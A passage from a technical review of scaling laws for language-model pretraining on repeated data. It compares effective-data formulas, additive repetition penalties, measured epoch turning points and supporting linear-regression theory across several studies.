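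In five of the six fits, four epochs are worth between 3.5U and 3.9U fresh tokens. The exception discounts only the data, and its low value probably comes from the faulty curve for fresh text, since the same version gives an R* of 23.8 once that curve is corrected. The ceiling varies much more, from about 4U to 96U. I would trust the formula for the first few epochs, treat its value at 16 epochs as a rough guide, and put little weight on the ceiling of 16U. Training settings also matter. Muennighoff and colleagues kept most of theirs fixed, and they expect that a higher learning rate, for example, would make returns diminish sooner.

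### The runs left out of the fit

In this formula, D' never decreases, so another epoch can never raise the predicted loss. In real runs, extra epochs can raise the loss, as they did for the 44-epoch models, whose final loss the formula greatly underestimated. Before fitting R*, Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters had raised the loss. They couldn't identify all of them because they had trained only one model on some datasets and had nothing to compare it with.

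Their reason was that a rise in loss is avoidable. They expected that suitable regularisation would turn the rise into a plateau, and in the extreme case a developer can use a smaller model or stop training earlier. Nobody therefore needs to know exactly how bad the loss would get past that point. They also tried a formula that allows the loss to rise, on a larger set of 296 runs that included the harmful cases, but rejected it because it made the value of repeated data fall too slowly.

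This is a sensible way to estimate the best result that repetition could give, but the group didn't show that regularisation would produce the plateau. The only remedy they tested was µP, a method for choosing settings such as the learning rate. They applied it to models far too large for 100 million tokens, and it made the loss even higher. They pointed out that µP doesn't set dropout, which they thought would help.

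Later evidence partly supports them. With standard weight decay, the formula explains only 58% of the variation among Lovelace and colleagues' multi-epoch runs. With weight decay ten times as strong, it explains 95%, so the assumption that loss levels off is much closer to the truth for well-regularised models. But with ordinary settings, loss may not level off. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that repeating data too many times made the loss rise instead of levelling off as the formula predicts. This happened with both ordinary pretraining text and the smaller datasets used to specialise a model.

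## What formula describes the cost of further repetition?

The best-supported formula so far is the Chinchilla law with every repeated token counted as fresh, plus a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. Lovelace and colleagues proposed it, and Chai and Xiong found nearly the same relationship in separate experiments. Their constants differ, and both groups fitted their main formulas to runs on repeated data with models of at most about 500 million parameters, so using either formula for a large model is a considerable extrapolation.

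### Where effective data fails

Under the effective-data formula, another pass never raises the predicted loss, so it never exceeds the predicted loss for a single pass over the same text. The separate discount for oversized models doesn't change this, because it depends only on N and U, not on the number of passes.

Real runs break both limits. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with a single pass over the same unique text, and 21 of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss, by up to 3.21 bits per byte. These were extreme runs, with 8 or 16 passes and no more than about three unique tokens per parameter. In fifteen of them, the loss was even higher than in the shortest fresh run, which had only 0.3 tokens per parameter, so their effective data could not be read off.

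They also tested the effective-data approach by fitting the curve for fresh text to the one-epoch runs, then choosing the best discount between 0 and 1 for each repeated run separately. The typical error on the repeated runs was still 28%. Fitting all the constants together reduced the error over the whole grid to 13%, but only by distorting the curve for fresh text. For the smallest model, trained on five fresh tokens per parameter, this fit predicted a loss of 1.79 bits per byte, while the measured loss was 1.28. Adding a penalty instead of discounting repeated data gave an error of 3% over the grid.

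### Adding a penalty

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, for up to 16 epochs. They trained the largest models for only one epoch, and no run that repeated data had more than about eight unique tokens per parameter.

The group first fitted the Chinchilla law to 60 single-epoch runs. They then used it to predict the loss of each repeated run as if all its tokens had been fresh, and compared the prediction with the measured loss. The difference is an estimate of the excess loss. It followed a power of the number of extra passes, and it was higher for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest formula with these properties has one new constant, P:

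L = E + A/N^a + B/(R × U)^b + P × (R − 1) × N/U

With one epoch, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. With more epochs, the third term keeps falling because the model learns from repeated text, while the last term rises by the same amount with every pass. Since each pass reduces the third term by less than the previous one did, the loss must eventually rise.

The fitted value of P is 0.023. Each extra pass therefore adds a penalty of 0.023 nats to the loss of a model with one unique token per parameter, and less than 0.005 nats with five unique tokens per parameter.

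A version with four constants gives the passes, the parameters and the unique tokens separate exponents. With the fitted values, the penalty is

3.271 × 10⁻⁷ × (R − 1)^1.675 × N^1.345 / U^0.855

Doubling the number of extra passes multiplies this penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model's size multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the unique text divides it by 1.8. Because the exponent on extra passes is above 1, each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

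### A worked example

The constants from the single-epoch runs are E = 1.8383, A = 216.58, a = 0.2999, B = 4,964.42 and b = 0.4274. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the first two terms of the law come to 2.495 nats and don't change with the number of epochs. The table adds the data term and the four-constant penalty. Its last column gives the loss under the effective-data formula with R* = 7.75, which the group fitted to the same runs.

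| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Data term plus penalty | Total loss | Total loss, effective data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 | 3.901 | 3.901 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 1.051 | 3.545 | 3.554 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 | 3.305 | 3.319 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 | 3.208 | 3.167 |
| 12 | 0.486 | 0.288 | 0.774 | 3.268 | 3.111 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 | 3.408 | 3.084 |

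The loss is lowest near eight epochs. Going from four epochs to eight lowers the data term by 0.199 nats and raises the penalty by 0.102, so the loss falls. Going from eight to twelve lowers the data term by only 0.092 and raises the penalty by 0.153. Training for sixteen epochs takes twice the compute of eight and gives a higher loss, though it is still 0.49 nats lower than after one epoch.

The effective-data column is slightly higher than the penalty formula for the first few epochs, but by sixteen epochs it is 0.32 nats too low and still falling. This is because it uses a single constant for both the early passes, which help nearly as much as fresh text, and the late ones, which do harm.

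For this model, the one-constant penalty puts the lowest loss at 8.4 epochs instead of 7.8. It is less accurate about the loss, giving 0.78 instead of 0.71 for the data term and penalty combined at eight epochs. At that point, Lovelace and colleagues put the uncertainty in the four-constant penalty at about 0.014 nats, or a tenth of its value.

### Does the penalty fit other runs?

The group repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb with more educational text. They also fitted every formula to 158 of the C4 runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published, this time including runs of up to 64 epochs. The table shows how much of the variation in loss among multi-epoch runs each formula explains.

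| Formula | Constants for repetition | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Older C4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 1 | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| Effective data and parameters | 2 | 58% | 63% | 87% |
| Penalty | 1 | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Penalty, with an exponent on N/U | 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Penalty, with separate exponents | 4 | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The effective-data formula and the simple penalty each have one constant for repetition, so comparing them is fair, and the penalty does much better in all three columns. The two-constant version adds almost nothing. On FineWeb its exponent is 1.05 ± 0.19, which is little evidence that the harm from repetition grows faster than N/U.

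The group developed the formula without the C4 runs, so those runs test its shape, but not its constants, which the group refitted. P on FineWeb-Edu was within 5% of its value on FineWeb, but on the C4 runs it was only an eighth as large. The exponent on the extra passes was 1.04 on the C4 runs, compared with 1.68 on FineWeb and 1.72 on FineWeb-Edu. Each extra pass in the C4 runs therefore did about as much damage as the one before, so the finding that repetition does more damage with every pass may not be general. Both studies used a weight decay of 0.1, so something else in their set-ups must explain the difference.

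*Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026) applies the four-constant penalty to models that generate particle-collision events instead of text. Of the 48 runs in its grid, 18 made a single pass over the data.

### Measuring the cost against fresh runs

Lovelace and colleagues estimated excess loss from a fitted law, while Chai and Xiong measured it by training a model on fresh text for every comparison. Their main grid has five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, seven training budgets from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs, for a total of 175 runs. All the text came from the CommonCrawl part of SlimPajama, a deduplicated corpus. Runs with the same model size and budget had the same number of steps and the same schedule, and differed only in the amount of unique text.

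The excess loss, in bits per byte, followed a single quantity:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

N includes the embedding parameters in this formula. If they are left out, the small models appear to have more excess loss than the formula predicts. The variable z is the same combination as in the simple penalty, and because its exponent is 1.07, the excess loss is almost proportional to z. The fit explains 96% of the variation among the 113 repeated runs whose excess loss was above 0.002 bits per byte, the smallest difference the experiment could resolve.

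For four epochs at the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, z is 3/5, or 0.6, and the excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. The next table gives the excess loss for other cases, ignoring the effect of embeddings.

| Epochs | 20 training tokens per parameter | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.002 | under 0.002 | under 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.002 | under 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
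| 16 | 0.29 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

Going from four epochs to eight increases the penalty from repetition about fivefold. When the number of training tokens is fixed, doubling the epochs also halves the amount of unique text, so z grows roughly with the square of the epoch count. Training longer on proportionally more unique text lowers the penalty. A small model trained on 300 tokens per parameter can make sixteen passes with about the same penalty as four passes at 20 tokens per parameter.

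A penalty of 0.012 bits per byte is about 0.03 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. The comparable penalty for the 8.7-billion-parameter model of Muennighoff and colleagues was about 0.012 nats, less than half as much. The two results are close enough to support the same advice about four epochs, but the constant 0.0203 clearly depends on how the models were trained. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, and weight decay lowers the penalty. They also trained most of their models with Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters). In a side experiment with a small model and 3.2 billion training tokens, the penalty for four epochs was 0.011 bits per byte with Muon and 0.005 with AdamW, the more common optimizer. At 32 epochs the penalties were 0.75 and 0.61, which are both severe.

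### When is a repeated token worth half a fresh one?

Chai and Xiong also used the fresh runs to value repeated tokens directly. For each model size, they drew a curve through the measured losses of the one-epoch runs and read the effective data of each repeated run from it. They then calculated the average value of a repeated token, as in the earlier five-epoch example.

In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget. Further passes lowered the average value of a repeated token, and it fell fastest when the model had little text for its size. After eight epochs, the average was zero or below at 5 training tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 at 300. Model size made little difference at a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

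The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

The formula gives 5.5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The measured values were between 4.0 and 5.3 for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the formula's estimates are slightly high in that range.

The half-value point comes later for longer runs because the excess loss from repetition falls faster than the benefit of fresh text. Doubling the unique text per parameter roughly halves the excess loss but reduces the improvement available from fresh text much less, so repeated text falls short of fresh text by a smaller fraction. In the published effective-data formula, with R* at about 15, the average repeated token keeps half its value until about the 25th epoch at every budget, before the discount for oversized models. That is far later than these measurements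 show.

Values for individual runs are less certain than the losses used to calculate them. One model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for a single pass over 50 billion. That gap implies a value of 0.85 for a repeated token. If the loss had been 0.002 higher or lower, the value would have been 0.63 or 1.12. With so much text per parameter, the curve for fresh data is nearly flat, so a small error in loss produces a large error in the equivalent number of fresh tokens.

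### Does a larger model pay more at the same ratio?

If a developer doubles both the model and its unique text, z stays the same, and under Chai and Xiong's main formula, so does the penalty for repetition. The four-constant penalty, however, rises by about 40% with every such doubling, because its exponents for N and U don't cancel. In another set of experiments, on a mixed corpus with models of up to 472 million parameters, Chai and Xiong found that the penalty at the same z fell by about 27% each time the model doubled in size.

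These differences look modest within the range of the experiments but are large at the scale of real models. For 8.7 billion parameters and four passes over 44 billion tokens, the four-constant penalty with its FineWeb values gives an excess loss of 0.038 nats. The simple penalty gives 0.014, much closer to the roughly 0.012 that the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues imply. The comparison mixes different training set-ups, so it doesn't prove the simple formula right. But a formula that fits small runs more closely may extrapolate worse, which is a reason to be cautious about the steeper exponents.

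Extrapolating to less text can fail too. Chai and Xiong used runs with at least a billion unique tokens to fit a surface that included both diminishing returns and a penalty. It explained 98% of the variation. They then tested it on models trained on 50 million and 206 million unique tokens, where it predicted that twelve epochs would beat one by 0.37 and 0.14 bits per byte. But twelve epochs were worse than one in all four tests, on web text and on code, by 0.06 to 0.59 bits per byte.

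### Do repeats lose value when text is plentiful?

Qin and colleagues kept the effective-data formula but let R*, which sets its ceiling, vary with the size of the model and the amount of unique text:

R* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

with K at about 56,000. They fitted it to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens and as many as 64 epochs. For 600 million parameters, R* is 10.5 with two unique tokens per parameter, 4.0 with 20 and 2.7 with 50. More text per parameter therefore makes each repeat worth less, which is the opposite of what Chai and Xiong measured.

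When the formula is multiplied out, model size nearly cancels. R* is proportional to U^−0.42 × N^0.01, so it depends almost entirely on the amount of unique text. Qin and colleagues emphasise that R* falls as models grow, but this happens when tokens per parameter stay fixed, which means larger models also get more text. The exponents are uncertain, with a 95% interval of −0.71 to −0.15 for the first exponent, so the near-perfect cancellation may be partly luck.

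The two papers define tokens per parameter differently. Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens, while Chai and Xiong also count repeats. This difference doesn't remove the conflict, because the two ratios rise and fall together at a fixed number of epochs. For a model with 360 million parameters trained for eight epochs at 5 training tokens per parameter, the formula of Qin and colleagues gives the average repeated token a value of 0.85, while the measured curves give zero or less. At 300 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives 0.46 and the measured curves give about 0.65.

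Weight decay probably explains much of the gap where text is scarce. Qin and colleagues tuned it, trying values up to 1.6, and found that runs with more repetition needed more. Chai and Xiong used none, which left their models free to overfit where the risk was greatest. Tuning it would improve those runs and raise the value of repeats when text is scarce.

The method used to estimate the value of a repeated token matters more where text is plentiful. Qin and colleagues inferred this value by inverting a law fitted to fresh text, so, as they acknowledge, any error in the law carries over to the value. Their one-epoch fit was typically off by about 4% of the loss, while the excess loss from four epochs was only 0.5% in the largest runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Removing the 15 worst of the 356 runs from Qin and colleagues' fit also raised its exponent for data from 0.30 to 0.44. When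 Chai and Xiong tried the same kind of inversion on their own grid, they found neither the rise with tokens per parameter nor a clear decline.

For models with little or no weight decay, the measured curves are the better evidence, and they show that repeated text stays useful for longer when more text is available. This agrees with the theoretical result for linear regression, where larger datasets can be repeated more. It is still unclear whether this holds for models with carefully tuned weight decay, because neither paper reports token values read from measured curves for such models.

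Qin and colleagues show that a constant R* is too simple. Letting it vary cut the error on runs left out of the fit from about 2.8% to 2.0%. But when they fitted the law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the larger ones, the typical error was 8%. This is not accurate enough to determine how many times a large model should repeat its data.

### The lowest loss a tuned model can reach

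*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a law, SoftQ, that predicts the lowest loss a model of a given size can reach on a given amount of unique text once the number of epochs, the weight decay and the learning rate are tuned. Because the epoch count is not an input, SoftQ can't predict how a ninth pass would affect the loss.

The group trained five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the settings for each of the 20 combinations. The best runs used 16 to 64 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the largest model's loss was 5.30 nats after one epoch and 3.34 with the best settings. A model with 257 million parameters and 200 million tokens did best with 16 epochs and a weight decay of 0.8. The worked example above used nearly the same model and dataset but a weight decay of 0.1,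 and its best number of epochs was about eight.

Xu and colleagues argue that the Chinchilla law has the wrong shape for this problem. It adds a term for the model and a term for the data, so the benefit of moving from 100 million to 400 million tokens is the same for every model. In their runs, larger models benefited more. A small model can't make full use of even 100 million tokens, so more text does little for it, while for a large model the shortage of text is the main constraint. SoftQ puts both shortages inside one bracket:

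L = E + (A/N^s + B/U^(s/(1 + a)))^(a/s)

The loss above E falls as N^−a when text is unlimited, since only the model term remains, and as U^(−a/(1 + a)) when the model is unlimited. The constant s sets how sharply the worse of the two shortages dominates. The idea comes from a theory in which a model learns separate skills, starting with those that appear most often in text, until it runs out of either parameters or examples.

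SoftQ has five constants, as many as the Chinchilla law, but fits these runs much better. Its typical error was 0.008 nats, compared with 0.027 for Chinchilla and 0.023 for the effective-data formula. When fitted without the 400-million-token runs, it predicted their losses to within about 0.006 nats, while the other two missed by more than 0.03. It also had the smallest error on the tuned runs that Kim and colleagues had published. But Xu and colleagues didn't test the added penalty, and their objection to Chinchilla doesn't apply to it, because the penalty contains N/U and so also makes extra text more valuable to a larger model.

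SoftQ's fitted constants are harder to believe than its shape. For an infinitely large model, the law reduces to 0.306 + 2.249 × U^−0.125 nats, where U is the number of unique tokens in billions. At a trillion unique tokens, this gives a loss of 1.25, far below the floor of about 1.8 in the Chinchilla fits. Differences in corpora and tokenizers could account for some of the gap. But the largest dataset in the fit was only four times the size of the smallest, which is too narrow a range to show where the loss would level off.

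## After how many epochs does validation loss stop falling, and what moves that point?

In experiments by Chai and Xiong on models of up to 2 billion parameters, validation loss stopped falling after anywhere from fewer than three epochs to more than 64. It stops falling sooner when a model has little unique text for its size. On 1 billion unique tokens of web text, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and a model with 2 billion parameters after about four.

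### Larger models turn sooner on the same text

Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same billion tokens from CommonCrawl, with a separate run for each epoch count. The table shows each model's loss minus its loss after one epoch, in bits per byte, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | 2 epochs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
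| 14 million | 71 | −0.031 | −0.051 | −0.062 | −0.072 | −0.071 | no clear rise by 64 |
| 31 million | 32 | −0.037 | −0.061 | −0.076 | −0.086 | −0.091 | no clear rise by 64 |
| 59 million | 17 | −0.041 | −0.068 | −0.083 | −0.090 | −0.094 | no clear rise by 64 |
| 127 million | 7.9 | −0.046 | −0.074 | −0.088 | −0.091 | −0.087 | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.085 | −0.076 | −0.056 | 7.9 |
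| 511 million | 2.0 | −0.067 | −0.101 | −0.102 | −0.070 | −0.009 | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | −0.063 | −0.091 | −0.068 | +0.019 | +0.191 | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 | 3.6 |

They estimated each turning point by fitting a parabola through the lowest measured loss and the losses on either side. The fractional epoch counts are therefore estimates that fall between the counts they tested. They also ran each setting only once.

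Larger models gain more from the second epoch, which lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's loss by about twice as much as the smallest model's. But their loss then starts rising sooner and rises much faster. After 32 epochs, the 127-million-parameter model's loss was barely above its minimum, while the largest model's was far higher than after a single epoch. Even so, the largest model had the lowest loss in the sweep, 0.964, after four epochs.

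Validation loss for the three smallest models flattened rather than reaching a clear minimum. The 14-million-parameter model's loss changed by less than 0.002 between 16 and 64 epochs, too little for the experiment to resolve, so the extra passes wasted compute without measurably raising the loss.

Chai and Xiong summarise the five measured turning points as

turning point ≈ 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51

so a model needs about four times as much unique text per parameter to double the number of useful passes. The exponent is uncertain, since leaving out one of the five models moves it anywhere between 0.39 and 0.61. The formula also fails just outside its range. It gives 19 epochs for the 59-million-parameter model, which showed no rise by 64.

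With more unique text, validation loss kept falling for more epochs, as the formula implies. The 1-billion-parameter model was still improving at eight epochs on 4 billion unique tokens, whereas on 1 billion its loss stopped falling after about four.

### Parameters matter, and computation hardly does

A larger model has more parameters and does more computation per token, and either could make its validation loss turn upward earlier. Xue and colleagues separated the two using T5 models, which learn to fill in hidden passages of text instead of predicting the next token. They report how accurately the models filled in held-out text, not the loss, and they did not estimate turning points.

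One study trained each model on about 34 billion tokens (2^35), using either fresh text throughout, 537 million unique tokens (2^29) for 64 epochs, or 134 million unique tokens (2^27) for 256 epochs. Accuracy fell as the amount of unique text shrank, and larger models overfitted more. With 134 million unique tokens, a model with 2.8 billion parameters did worse than a 783-million-parameter model trained on four times as many unique tokens, despite using far more compute.

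To vary parameters and computation separately, Xue and colleagues changed the design of the network:

- Sharing parameters between layers halved the number of parameters without changing the computation. This model suffered less from repetition.
- A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It had about twice the parameters for similar computation, and it overfitted badly.
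- Reusing the same layers several times multiplied the computation by two or four while the number of parameters stayed about the same. These models were slightly more accurate, with no clear increase in the damage from repetition.

Overfitting curves matched most closely between ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models of similar total size. An ordinary model with 784 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 701 million followed almost the same curve, although the second did only 39% as much computation. A pair with 2.8 and 2.4 billion parameters behaved the same way. Raising the number of experts per layer from 4 to 16 and then 64 increased the damage each time.

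This suggests that the N that matters for repetition in a mixture-of-experts model is its total number of parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token. The match isn't exact, since a small model with 64 experts per layer did not reproduce the behaviour of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each expert may have processed too little text to train fully. All these runs also repeated very small corpora dozens or hundreds of times, so they are weak evidence of how a mixture-of-experts model behaves over three or four passes.

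Xue and colleagues also tested whether the number of passes is harmful in itself. They repeated a corpus of 134 million tokens and one of 537 million tokens 256 times each, by their count. (Their stated batch sizes and step counts come to 128 passes for each.) Accuracy deteriorated only with the smaller corpus.

That comparison was flawed because the run on the larger corpus also processed four times as many tokens per step. This probably understated the benefit of the larger corpus, since the group found that larger batches make overfitting worse. In a follow-up, they kept the batch size fixed and gave the larger corpus four times as many steps, and that run still showed little damage.

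### Sparse models

If overfitting depends on the number of parameters, a network with many of its connections removed might tolerate more repetition. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied sparse models, in which a fixed share of the parameters is zero at any time. During training, their method regularly deletes the weakest connections and adds the same number elsewhere at random. They trained 500 models with 15 million to 960 million nonzero parameters on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens of C4, for up to 16 epochs.

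As in the other studies, the gap between repeated and fresh text widened with model size and narrowed with more unique text. Sparsity narrowed it too, even between models with the same number of nonzero parameters, and most clearly when about half the parameters were zero. The group fitted the effective-data formula and let its constant R* vary with sparsity. R* rose from 4.4 for ordinary models to 6.9 at 50% sparsity, so repeated text lost its value more slowly. (An appendix swaps the constants for data and model size, which would make the starting value 11.1. The increase is 57% either way.)

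With 1.3 billion unique tokens and around 10^20 operations, the best ordinary model had about 2 billion parameters and was trained for 8 epochs. The best model with half its weights set to zero had about 1 billion nonzero parameters and was trained for 12 epochs. The operation count assumes hardware can skip the zeros, which current implementations often can't do efficiently.

The result is consistent with the finding about mixture-of-experts models. Extra experts add trainable parameters, whereas Wu and colleagues held the number of nonzero parameters constant. They suggest that sparse training spreads its updates over a larger pool of connections, so no fixed set of parameters keeps adapting to the same text, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The half-sparse models also used twice the learning rate of the ordinary ones, and the effective-data formula can't express a rise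 in loss. The experiment therefore shows that returns from repetition diminish more slowly with sparse training, but it doesn't measure how far sparsity moves the turning point.

### When the text grows with the model

Developers rarely give a much larger model the same amount of text as a smaller one. In a second sweep, Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The models had 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, so the corpus grew from about 58 million to 3 billion tokens. Each model made between 1 and 12 passes over its corpus.

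On web text, the point at which validation loss stopped falling hardly changed with model size. It was 3.7 epochs for the smallest model, 4.4 for one with 0.8 billion parameters and 4.2 for the largest. On GitHub code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5 epochs. A developer who wants to apply an epoch count from small models to a larger one should therefore increase the unique text in proportion to model size.

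The two sweeps disagree about the number of epochs, though. They nearly overlap at about 360 million parameters and 0.9 billion tokens of web text, where the second gives a turning point of 4.3 epochs and the first implies 6 or 7. The runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, and Chai and Xiong also estimated the turning points differently, fitting a parabola to all six epoch counts in the second sweep. The loss curve is so flat near its lowest point that these choices affect the estimate, and the turning point is uncertain by about 50% even for one group's models on one source of text.

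A third sweep trained models with 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Half of those tokens came from a subset that the model saw two or eight times, and the rest were fresh. The sweep measured excess loss, so it doesn't show when validation loss stops falling. With eight repeats, the excess fell from 0.032 bits per byte in the smallest model to 0.022 in the largest on web text, and from 0.034 to 0.027 on code. With two repeats, it was at most about 0.004 at any model size.

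The penalty was a third smaller for larger models on web text and a fifth smaller on code. Much of this difference probably reflects the embedding table's shrinking share of the parameters. On code, the penalty barely changed between 361 million and 1.2 billion parameters, from 0.0270 to 0.0267. There is little reason to expect it to keep shrinking in much larger models.

### One ratio behind the three sweeps

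Depending on which sweep you look at, larger models seem to tolerate less repetition, the same amount, or slightly more. The quantity z = (R − 1) × N/U, which tracks the excess loss, explains these differences. The table gives z at four epochs, ignoring embeddings, as a model grows tenfold.

| What stays fixed | Unique tokens, 100 million parameters | Unique tokens, 1 billion parameters | z, smaller model | z, larger model |
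|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 250 million | 2.5 billion | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 training tokens per parameter | 500 million | 5 billion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first row is the only one where the larger model has less text per parameter, and the only one where the harm from four epochs grows with model size. Xue and colleagues also held the corpus fixed when they compared model sizes, which is why their larger models overfitted more.

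The ratio determines the harm, but the turning point also depends on the benefit of another pass. With the simple penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, the benefit and the harm balance at

turning point = (b × B × U^(1−b) / (P × N))^(1/(1+b))

where b and B come from the data term of the scaling law and P is the size of the penalty. With their constants, doubling the unique text raises the turning point by 32%, and doubling the model lowers it by 38%. For a billion unique tokens, the formula gives about 22 epochs for the 127-million-parameter model and 3.7 for the 2-billion-parameter one, once embeddings are included. Chai and Xiong measured 15.3 and 3.6. That is fair agreement between two groups that used different corpora and training methods.

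Doubling both the model and its text lowers the predicted turning point by 19%, even though their ratio, N/U, stays the same. With a larger corpus, each further pass improves the loss less but does the same harm. The turning point falls by only about 10% per doubling if the data exponent is 0.19, the value Chai and Xiong found in their one-epoch runs.

Yet their measured turning point on web text didn't fall. The embedding table may again be responsible. Its share of the parameters shrank from more than half in the smallest model to 7% in the largest, which lowered the total number of parameters per unique token. By this calculation, that almost exactly offset the expected decline. In models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, embeddings are too small a share to offset the decline. The turning point at a fixed ratio could therefore fall slowly as models grow, but nobody has run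 this sweep at that scale.

The ratio is also a poor guide to extreme repetition. For the T5 model with 247 million parameters that made 256 passes over 134 million tokens, z is about 470. Chai and Xiong's formula would then give a penalty of almost 15 bits per byte, though guessing every byte at random gives a loss of only 8. The T5 model's accuracy actually fell from 64.6% to 61.7%. The main problem is that the formula was fitted to models that made at most 16 passes, though the T5 model's training task also differs from next-token prediction.

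### The kind of text and the training task

How soon validation loss starts to rise depends on the data source, which is consistent with the earlier rise on GitHub code. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens from each. Loss fell through at least four epochs on every source. By sixteen epochs, the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest value, while the loss on books had not risen.

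The rise was larger for sources with lower unigram entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses different tokens. Code uses a few tokens very often, so its entropy is low. The correlation was strong (−0.89) but based on only seven sources and one small model. One plausible reason is that repetitive text contains less to learn per token, so a model exhausts it sooner.

Quality in the usual sense seems to matter less. To test the Galactica developers' idea that good text limits the harm, Xue and colleagues repeated 134 million tokens of Wikipedia instead of ordinary web pages. After further training to answer questions about short passages, the models pretrained on repeated Wikipedia scored 2.3 points lower than models pretrained on fresh text, and those pretrained on repeated web pages scored 1.9 points lower. Good text didn't protect the model after 256 passes, but this is weak evidence about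 whether it helps after four.

The training task can also move the turning point. Xue and colleagues compared T5's usual task with UL2, a mixture that includes filling in hidden text and predicting what comes next. A model trained on the small corpus with the usual task was less accurate than one trained on fresh text, but its accuracy never declined during training. With UL2, accuracy began to fall early. Their explanation is that UL2 makes a model learn faster and therefore memorise faster.

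Regularisation also affects when validation loss stops falling. Chai and Xiong used none, so their turning points probably come earlier than those of the tuned runs of Xu and colleagues, which did best with 16 to 64 epochs although many had even less text per parameter.

### Why might a larger corpus bear more passes?

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* gives a mathematical account of the benefit of a larger corpus. It defines the effective reuse rate, E, as

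E(R, U) = (size of the smallest fresh dataset that does as well in one pass) / U

E is the effective data divided by U, the size of the dataset, with the best learning rate used for both the repeated-data run and the single-pass run it is compared with. If four passes over a dataset are as good as one pass over four times as much data, E is 4.

The paper proves that E can grow with U in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs, and the correct answers contain random noise with variance σ². Training adjusts the weights after each example, at a constant learning rate. For a large dataset, the error above the unavoidable minimum is approximately

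c × log(R × U) / (R × U) when R is much smaller than log U

σ² × d / (2U) when R is much larger than log U

where c depends on the inputs and the noise. The first expression contains only R × U, the total number of training steps. A repeated example therefore helps as much as a new one, and E is close to R. The second expression doesn't contain R at all. It is the error due to noise in the U answers themselves, and further passes can't remove it because they show the model the same noise again.

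Setting the one-pass error on a larger fresh dataset equal to the second expression locates the plateau. This gives a limit on E of k × log U, where k is a quarter of the average variance of the inputs divided by the smallest variance. The limit grows slowly with U, rising by only a third when U goes from a billion examples to a trillion.

A talk on *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* offers an intuition for the early passes. One pass over a very large dataset has close to the average effect of datasets that size, so a second pass over the same examples moves the model in much the same way as a pass over new ones. In a small dataset, chance peculiarities account for more of the effect, and each pass reinforces them.

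The plateau grows faster when the data resemble language, in which a few features are common and many are rare. In the paper's second model, each example shows one feature. The i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to i^(−f) and is learned at a speed proportional to i^(−s), where s is larger than f because rare features are also fainter.

After R passes, the model has learned roughly the first (R × U)^(1/s) features. But the dataset contains only about the first U^(1/f). Extra passes stop helping once the model has learned everything present, which happens at about

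R = U^(s/f − 1)

In a simulation with s = 4.5 and f = 3.5, theory predicts that the number of useful passes grows as dataset size to the power 0.286, and the measured exponent was 0.279. Ten times as much data would then support almost twice as many useful passes, because a larger dataset contains more rare, faint features, which take many passes to learn.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route, and their theory also allows the error to rise. Apart from a term for the model's limited size, the error has two main parts for a large model:

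(R × U)^(−(t−1)/s) + (R × U)^(1/s) / U

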